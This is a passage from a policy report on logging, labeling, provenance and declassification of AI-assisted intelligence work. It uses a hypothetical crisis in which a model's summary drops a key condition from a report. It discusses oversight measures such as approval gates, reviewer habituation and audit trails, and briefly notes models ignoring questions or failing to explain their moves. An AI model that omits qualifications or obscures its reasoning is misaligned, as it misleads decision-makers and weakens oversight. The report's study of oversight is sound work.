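An identifier that survives downgrading would help to catch this. ICD 206 allows one kind, the IC Identifier, to remain as the only part of an endnote because it is unclassified and releasable. Agencies could give AI log entries a similar identifier, but the numbers should be random. The invented endnote for the port summary used the number 2026-118204, which tells an ally roughly how much the agency uses AI. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from serial numbers in the same way. If an ally has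 seen four entries and 118,204 is the highest, the standard estimate for the year so far is:

118,204 × (1 + 1/4) − 1 ≈ 147,750 entries

The notice that AI was used is more likely to survive than the endnote, because ICD 505 requires it separately and doesn't limit it to recipients inside the US government. The notice belongs in the text, because staff will remove it with the rest of the sourcing if it appears only in an endnote. Staff could still remove it from the text under ICD 505's exception for sources and methods. Agencies should apply that exception only to revealing details, such as which dialect a model translated, and keep the statement that AI contributed, which is rarely secret.

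If an agency has to hide the fact that information came from a foreign government, the marking rules in the eCFR require it to mark the document as if it were wholly of US origin, which goes beyond leaving out the source. Agencies should not extend that practice to AI by crediting machine-written text to a person, because in the fallacy experiment, crediting text to a person made readers less critical of it.

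### The duty to list the sources of a marking

Under the executive order, anyone who summarizes or extracts classified information must already carry its markings forward, identify themselves by name or personal identifier, and list the source documents. If there are several sources, they mark the new document "Derived From: Multiple Sources" and include or attach the list.

This is a working precedent for provenance. It applies across the government, links each document to earlier ones, and requires a named person even when a model wrote the text. For the port summary, the list would include report 31 unless the analyst relied on a classification guide instead. If the report was listed, an investigator could learn that it was among the model's inputs even after the agency had deleted the log.

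However, the list is less precise than a provenance graph. It shows why a document is secret but not what evidence supports its claims, so it can leave out the newspaper article. It also covers the document as a whole, without linking particular sentences to particular reports.

Compliance has also been poor. ISOO (2009) told agencies that its inspections showed the duty to list sources was "in large measure not being fulfilled." That finding is old, but marking problems persist. The DoD Inspector General (2025) recommended that US Central Command review its procedures to make sure staff properly marked each portion of a classified document. People skip these steps because they are tedious and nobody notices until much later. Software that already records every attachment could produce the source list without staff input, which is a strong argument for automatic provenance.

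The marking regulation also provides a precedent for logging edits. It requires classified wikis to be able to record who made each change, what it was and when.

Another part of the regulation could discourage agencies from keeping logs. Working papers, which are drafts that staff expect to revise, initially need only a date and an overall marking. If an office keeps them for more than 180 days, it must mark them like finished documents, with a classification level for each paragraph and a list of sources. AI outputs that analysts plan to rewrite arguably fit the definition. The forty-person office would then have to mark 600,000 exchanges a year, and deleting them on day 179 would be easier. Agencies need either software that marks entries automatically or a ruling from ISOO that one marking can cover the whole log. ISOO (2026) has issued guidance on using classified information with AI,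 which would be a suitable place for such a ruling.

### Who should hold the log, the agency or the supplier?

An agency can keep the log on its own classified network or leave it with the company that runs the model. ICD 505 requires AI to run on systems approved for the classification of the data it handles, so a classified prompt must stay on such a system, whether the agency or the company owns the system.

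*GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, an online summary of an April 2026 audit, reports that companies operate 5,500 classified computer systems and had 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. The summary gives no comparable figure for government networks, so these numbers do not show that companies are less secure than the government. But a company that serves several agencies could accumulate prompts from all of them, which would make it a very attractive target.

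A supplier's copy of the log helps an investigator because a manager at the agency cannot quietly edit it. The supplier may also know things that the agency's log lacks, such as when it changed a filter. But the supplier has a stake in the findings if its model caused the error, and its contract may end years before anyone investigates. According to eCFR, cleared contractors must list the sources of a classification marking, as officials must, but that list does not contain the prompt.

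It is better for the agency to hold the text and the supplier to hold hashes and a history of model versions. An investigator would then need records from both, so the contract should require the supplier to hand over its records before the contract ends. The contract should also bar the supplier from training models on the log. A model trained on it might be able to reproduce classified prompts, and under ICD 505's default all of that model's outputs would carry the highest marking found among those prompts.

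Unclassified prompts also carry a risk, because they can go to an ordinary commercial service and together reveal a plan. If the supplier deletes them quickly, the agency reduces that risk but loses the record. To keep a record anyway, the agency can send prompts through its own gateway, which saves a copy on a government network before passing each one on.

### Declassifying the log

Under the executive order, records of permanent historical value are normally declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if no one has reviewed them, but there are many exceptions. A derived document stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of its sources. Report 31 came from a clandestine human source. If it could reveal that person's identity, it is exempt from automatic declassification even at 50 years and stays classified until the end of the year in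 which it turns 75. A 2026 summary that inherits this exemption, including its line about freight berths, would stay classified until December 31, 2101, unless someone reviewed and declassified it sooner.

The way an agency files its log also affects when entries are declassified. If it treats ten years of entries as a single block of records, the 25 years run from the newest entry. A prompt from 2026 in a block that ends in 2036 would be due for declassification in 2061 instead of 2051. Closing the block every year avoids the delay.

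Reviewers will also have to refer some records to other agencies. A prompt with reports from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department contains secrets belonging to all three, and each must have a chance to claim an exemption. ISOO has tried to reduce the number of referrals, and in July 2026 it issued new guidance on which historical information reviewers should refer to the State Department.

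AI logs would add many duplicate documents. If analysts attached the same report to 200 prompts, a simple log would hold 200 copies, and different reviewers might black out different words in each. Comparing the copies could then reveal the words that some reviewers had hidden. Storing each report once and linking the prompts to it lets reviewers redact it once for every prompt.

Agencies will not keep most of a log permanently. They destroy temporary records on schedule, usually long before automatic declassification would apply, which leaves less to review than the size of the log suggests. But the permanent part will contain the prompts behind major decisions, and those are the hardest to release. The 9/11 Commission wrote a summary of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence document that presidents receive each morning, covering al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three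 years before the attacks. The 7,000-word summary was still classified more than two decades later, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The Board, which advises the president and Congress on such records, was still pressing for a review of the summary in September, according to its blog post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026). Reading time cannot explain that delay, so faster software would not necessarily have prevented it.

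Software could still help with the rest. The CIA showed the Board several declassification tools in July 2025, and a University of Maryland laboratory has been testing AI models on real records. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* describes the laboratory's earlier success in work for the Pentagon. Good provenance would make such tools more reliable. Once reviewers release report 31, software could find every sentence that came only from that report and propose releasing those too. A person would still have to check whether the released sentences together reveal something that none reveals alone.

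## Can logging and labeling keep up with a crisis?

Under ICD 206, a US sourcing rule, ODNI already lets an agency send out an assessment without full sourcing when there is no time to add it, for example in a crisis. The agency must reissue the assessment with the missing sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days.

This protects people who read the assessment later, such as investigators and historians, but not an official who acts on it within two hours. Officials who keep using the assessment may also wait a long time for the fully sourced version, since a committee that met twice a day could hold 60 meetings before the deadline. The directive doesn't require agencies to mark what changed in that version. It also requires them to keep the fully sourced version but doesn't mention the hurried one, which an investigator needs because it is what the official read. The Federal Records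 Act may require agencies to keep the hurried version anyway.

Under a separate exception, an agency can ask ODNI in writing to exempt a whole type of product from particular rules if it expects "mission critical circumstances" to keep preventing compliance. A crisis update that a model rewrites every hour might seem to qualify, and an exemption could remove even the duty to add the sources later. ODNI should be reluctant to grant one, because software that fills in endnotes from the log would do most of the work the agency says it has no time for.

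### Two hours to a decision

Suppose the port crisis unfolds like this:

- **06:00** The border talks have stalled, and a warning reports military trucks on the road to the port.
- **06:20** A model summarizes the sixty reports on the country's armed forces and drops the condition from report 31.
- **07:10** NSC staff start drafting an options paper with a model's help.
- **08:00** The principals, the cabinet-level officials on the council, meet to decide whether to send ships.

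The staff have 50 minutes to write the paper. If it has 30 paragraphs and marking each one by hand takes two minutes, the marking takes:

30 × 2 = 60 minutes

The marking alone would take longer than the time available for the whole paper. Two people could finish the marking in half an hour, but both of them have to write the paper. If the draft is ready at 07:45, one person can mark seven paragraphs before the meeting.

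There are three quicker options, and they serve different purposes.

| Method | Staff time before 08:00 | Helps the principals judge the paper? | Helps find the cause of an error? | Helps historians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic capture of prompts, outputs and drafts | None | No | Yes, for text that passed through the system | Yes, if the agency keeps it |
| One-line notice on the document | About a minute | A little, if it is specific | Barely | Barely |
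| Full annotation afterwards | None, but an hour later on | Only at later meetings | Yes, especially with a log to work from | Yes |

An agency can use all three, but none of them corrects the sentence about the port before the meeting. The staff should spend any spare minutes on checking. At three minutes per citation, they could check the five sentences that matter most to the options, including the one about the port, against the original reports in 15 minutes. Finding the missing condition at 07:55 would help the principals far more than marking 30 paragraphs would. The CIA analyst could find it earlier, before the staff start writing at 07:10.

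The notice can then describe what happened: "A model summarized the reporting. Staff checked only paragraphs 3 and 4 against the originals." A notice that only mentions AI would probably change little, judging by the experiments on plain labels. Nobody seems to have tested the more specific wording in a crisis, but a principal who reads it at least has an obvious question to ask.

The deadline for full annotation should depend on when the next decision is due. If the principals meet again at 14:00 and still rely on the 08:00 paper, the staff should annotate it by then, which is realistic because the work takes an hour. They should leave the original version unchanged and send any correction to everyone who received it.

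### Records that people fill in afterwards

Hospitals have studied a similar problem, because teams treating a cardiac arrest also have little time for paperwork. Morris, Couperus and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of "Real-Time" Electronic Health Record Documentation*, compared two records of each of 52 cardiac arrests in one intensive care unit. One nurse was responsible for entering events in an electronic record as they happened. Another nurse on the team separately noted whether the treatment met certain standards.

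The second nurses reported that 47 patients received epinephrine within five minutes, while the electronic records showed 42. Nobody knows which figure was right. The second nurses could see the electronic records and overruled them where they were confident the records were wrong.

Morris and colleagues also cite a survey in which most nurses admitted filling in the "real-time" record after the event. Nearly 43% thought that waiting made the record more accurate, partly because they could check details with colleagues.

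Simulations give a clearer answer because researchers know what happened. In one that Morris and colleagues cite, tablet records captured 88% of what video of the event showed, compared with 68% for paper records. *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* found a median timing error of 38 seconds with an app designed for use during the emergency and 2 minutes 51 seconds with the hospital's usual system. Records from the two systems were about equally complete.

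These errors are small by the standards of a policy debate, but a crisis paper written from memory days later could easily contain larger ones. Suppose the case officer sends a correction at 07:52. An investigator needs to know whether it arrived before the staff printed the paper. People's memories may not settle that, but a log timestamped by the system's own clock would. The annotators could then concentrate on what the log lacks, such as who checked which paragraph, where comparing notes with colleagues helps.

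### Should an officer approve each output?

*Regulating LLMs in Warfare* (Solomon, 2026), a student paper written for a course on AI governance and published in a Stanford journal in January 2026, proposes a stricter process for the US military. An officer of at least grade O-5 (a lieutenant colonel or Navy commander) or a designated civilian equivalent would have to approve a model's output before anyone could use it operationally in strategic or crisis-sensitive planning. A decision log would hold the prompt, the output and "a brief justification."

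Solomon also proposes a Pentagon committee that would keep a central, encrypted log of everything the military's language models generate, for at least five years. If the military used a model's recommendation, the person who approved it would be legally and ethically responsible for the outcome.

The justification is the best part of the proposal, because automatic capture can't show why a person accepted an output. Five years is also much longer than the one-year minimum in ICD 206. But a central log would put secrets from many compartments in one place, and the rule would not cover the CIA or civilian NSC staff. Solomon expects commanders to object that approvals and logging slow them down, and would respond by giving military leaders seats on the committee, which might win their support but wouldn't reduce the delay.

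The required rank may also sound more senior than it is, since O-5 officers in Washington often draft papers themselves. The proposal doesn't bar the person who wrote the prompt from approving the answer, so a single officer could ask for three options, approve the answer and write the justification.

Even an independent approver could not read much in the time available. Suppose the options paper took 20 exchanges with the model. At the earlier average of 24 minutes each, reading them with their attachments would take:

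20 × 24 = 480 minutes, or eight hours

An approver with 50 minutes could read two. If the outputs averaged 400 words and the approver read only those, at 250 words a minute, it would take:

20 × 400 ÷ 250 = 32 minutes

That is feasible, but it wouldn't catch the port error, because the sentence "The general staff plans to move two air-defense batteries to the port" looks correct to anyone who hasn't opened report 31.

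Reviews of AI-written code offer some evidence on whether approval becomes routine. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 such reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

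The AI code may have improved over those seven months, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They suspect that habit played a part, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

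A duty officer in the third week of a crisis might form such a habit, but an officer who approves one output in a two-hour emergency doesn't have time to. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, and an agency could use its log to do both.

Time pressure can weaken people's scrutiny of AI output. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants who were short of time put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. One admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. But participants also checked important work more carefully, and another would not use an AI output directly for a high-priority task. A crisis combines high stakes with very little time, and the study doesn't show which would affect a military officer's scrutiny more.

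The officer would check more carefully if there were less to approve. Instead of approving 20 outputs, the officer could approve the five sentences that the options depend on most. For each one, the officer should have to write on the form which report supports it and what that report leaves uncertain. To fill in the uncertainty for the port, the officer would have to learn that the move depends on the talks. The system could also record whether the officer opened the report and for how long, so that an inspector general could later identify approvals that took four seconds.

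### What automatic capture misses

Much of a crisis takes place outside any AI system. At 06:40 an analyst might phone a deputy secretary to say that air defenses are moving to the port. The deputy secretary may form a view before anyone writes the options paper. The log records the model's output but not the call, and the paper's AI label comes too late to affect that first impression.

Some rules cover such conversations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What records are required to provide for adequate documentation of agency business?*, agencies must require records of "all substantive decisions and commitments reached orally," including by phone. This regulation applies to the Pentagon and the CIA but not to the NSC, and it might not cover a call that only passed on information. ICD 206's one-year rule for preserving sources covers an analyst's phone conversation only if an assessment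 cites it.

A short note would fill much of this gap. After each call, the analyst could enter the time, the other person's name, the main claim and its source. If each note takes one minute, six calls before 08:00 would add six minutes of work. An AI transcription tool could save that time, but its transcript would be another machine output and could change "discussed" to "plans," so the agency would have to keep the audio too.

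Personal devices are harder to deal with. Secure rooms generally ban phones, but an official at home at 06:00 has one within reach and may ask a public chatbot about the port, and the agency's log won't include the exchange. Officials who use their own devices also decide what to hand over, as happened with the Signal messages. According to American Oversight, which is suing the Department of Homeland Security over its records, the department switched off its automatic text-message archive in April 2025. Its officers now have to capture their own messages and forward them, which federal law requires within 20 days. Giving officials an approved tool on an approved phone would work better than relying on their diligence after a crisis.

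Text that staff retype from a screen is easier to trace to the log. Classified and unclassified networks are separate, so people sometimes read a sentence on one screen and type it on another. Software can still match the words to the log if the passage is long enough and the typist changed little.

White House taping was more complete when no one had to remember to start it. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had to press a button, so some conversations went unrecorded, as Tom Blanton of the National Security Archive told The World (2014). Richard Nixon's aides first tried note-takers, but Nixon found them intrusive, according to the Nixon Library's *White House Tapes*. In 1971 the aides chose recorders that started when someone spoke, because the chief of staff believed that Nixon would forget to use a switch. The recorders produced an almost complete record of the president's daily conversations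 until July 1973, though the sound was poor.

An AI platform with a "save this conversation" button would let users choose what goes on the record, the same problem as with Kennedy's and Johnson's manually operated taping systems. Agencies should turn logging on for everyone and not let users turn it off.

Even President Kennedy's partial record was very valuable. The JFK Library's *White House Tape Recordings* describes more than 20 hours of tape from the committee that managed the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. In the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Sheldon Stern, then the library's historian, compared the tapes with Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. Robert Kennedy wrote that he had supported a blockade, but on the tapes he kept pressing for an invasion. He also wrote that Secretary of State Dean Rusk often could not attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the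 20 recorded meetings.

Robert Kennedy had political reasons to improve the story, so his case is not a fair test of ordinary memory. But officials who have just handled a crisis often have such reasons. A log of AI prompts would not have settled who argued for an invasion, because people made those arguments aloud in a meeting. Historians of AI-assisted decisions will need notes or recordings of the discussions as well as the logs.

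### Does keeping a record slow decisions?

Automatic capture takes no staff time, because the system saves text that is already passing through it. Even if saving delayed each answer by a second, it would add only 20 seconds over 20 exchanges. Forms and approvals take staff time, and so does deciding whether to believe the model's output.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military actions and predicted the results. The experts immediately asked about the system behind it, because they wanted to know why it made its recommendations before they would trust them. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down.

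They also saw the opposite danger, that a group short of time might defer to the AI. One participant compared having it in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The workshop was a discussion and measured neither effect, but it suggests that a good record could save time. If experts first ask where a recommendation came from, they can find out faster by following a link to report 31 than by calling the CIA.

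A game at George Mason University gives a rough idea of how long forms take to fill out. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in December 2023. Nine people played the Deputies Committee, the NSC group just below the principals, while GPT-4 played a second committee facing the same events. Each turn lasted about 40 minutes, with roughly 30 spent on discussion and 10 on survey forms. On the forms, the players ranked their goals, chose actions and stated whether the discussion had changed their minds.

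A quarter of the time would be more than 12 of the staff's 50 minutes in the port timeline. The organizers designed the forms for research, so a crisis record could be much shorter. But the question about changed minds is worth keeping, because the answer can't be found in a log of prompts.

The game also showed two reasons to keep prompts and outputs. First, GPT-4 ignored some of the questions, and the organizers chose not to ask again. Today's models are far better, but an investigator can only notice an unanswered question by comparing the output with the prompt. Second, the human players said afterwards that they would have considered, and often adopted, some of GPT-4's ideas, such as planning for evacuations, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. A model can thus affect a decision by adding an option that nobody else had thought of, and the finished paper may not show where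 that option came from.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later game at the same university. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defense attachés and other military representatives faced a version of ChatGPT playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. The five turns covered about 24 hours. The organizers kept all the human and AI outputs, but experts who reviewed the game often couldn't tell why the AI had chosen a move. The AI's instructions asked for a rationale of two or three sentences, but it tended to describe what the move achieved.

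Wolfe recommends making the AI write a "decision audit" each turn, listing the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. For an options paper, this would preserve the discarded options for historians without taking up staff time. Investigators should treat the audit as cautiously as a model's written reasoning.

Other recent exercises have had different aims. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior German, Dutch and French officials about criminals using an AI model to launch cyberattacks. In those sessions, the AI caused the crisis rather than advising on it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for putting AI systems into wargames to see how decision-making holds up under stress.

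No public exercise appears to have tested logging or labeling under time pressure. An exercise could give several teams the port crisis with the same error in the 06:20 summary. Some teams would mark every paragraph by hand, and others would rely on automatic capture and check five sentences. The organizers would record which teams found the error by 08:00 and which delivered their papers late.

### Does keeping a record make people less candid?

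The best evidence on candor comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for future meetings, although Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

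*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to compare transcripts from before and after the change. Meetings became less interactive and more scripted, much as Greenspan had feared. Because the economy changed over the same period, the study also compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones.

In each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics after the change. In the more spontaneous policy discussion that followed, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, but they also gained influence over what their colleagues talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

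The balance could be worse in a crisis, because nobody has weeks to prepare for an 08:00 meeting. The discussion would resemble the spontaneous part, where dissent declined. A junior analyst who doubts the port report might keep quiet or avoid asking the model a question that could look foolish later.

But the committee's members had always known about the tape recorders. They changed their behavior when they learned that the public would read the transcripts. Nixon also spoke freely in front of recorders, expecting to keep the tapes as personal property. Those tapes later helped end his presidency. An agency can therefore keep a full log and still protect candor by limiting who reads it.

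Most analysts have more reason to worry about a manager reading the log next month than about the public, who may not see it for decades. An agency could bar managers from reading their staff's prompts except in a formal inquiry, and show analysts a list of every search that included their own prompts. It should also watch for people avoiding the system. If exploratory questions fell sharply after the agency announced that it would keep prompts for longer, the objection about candor would have some direct support. A fall could also mean that analysts had moved their questions to the phone or to a personal chatbot, where the agency would have no record of them.
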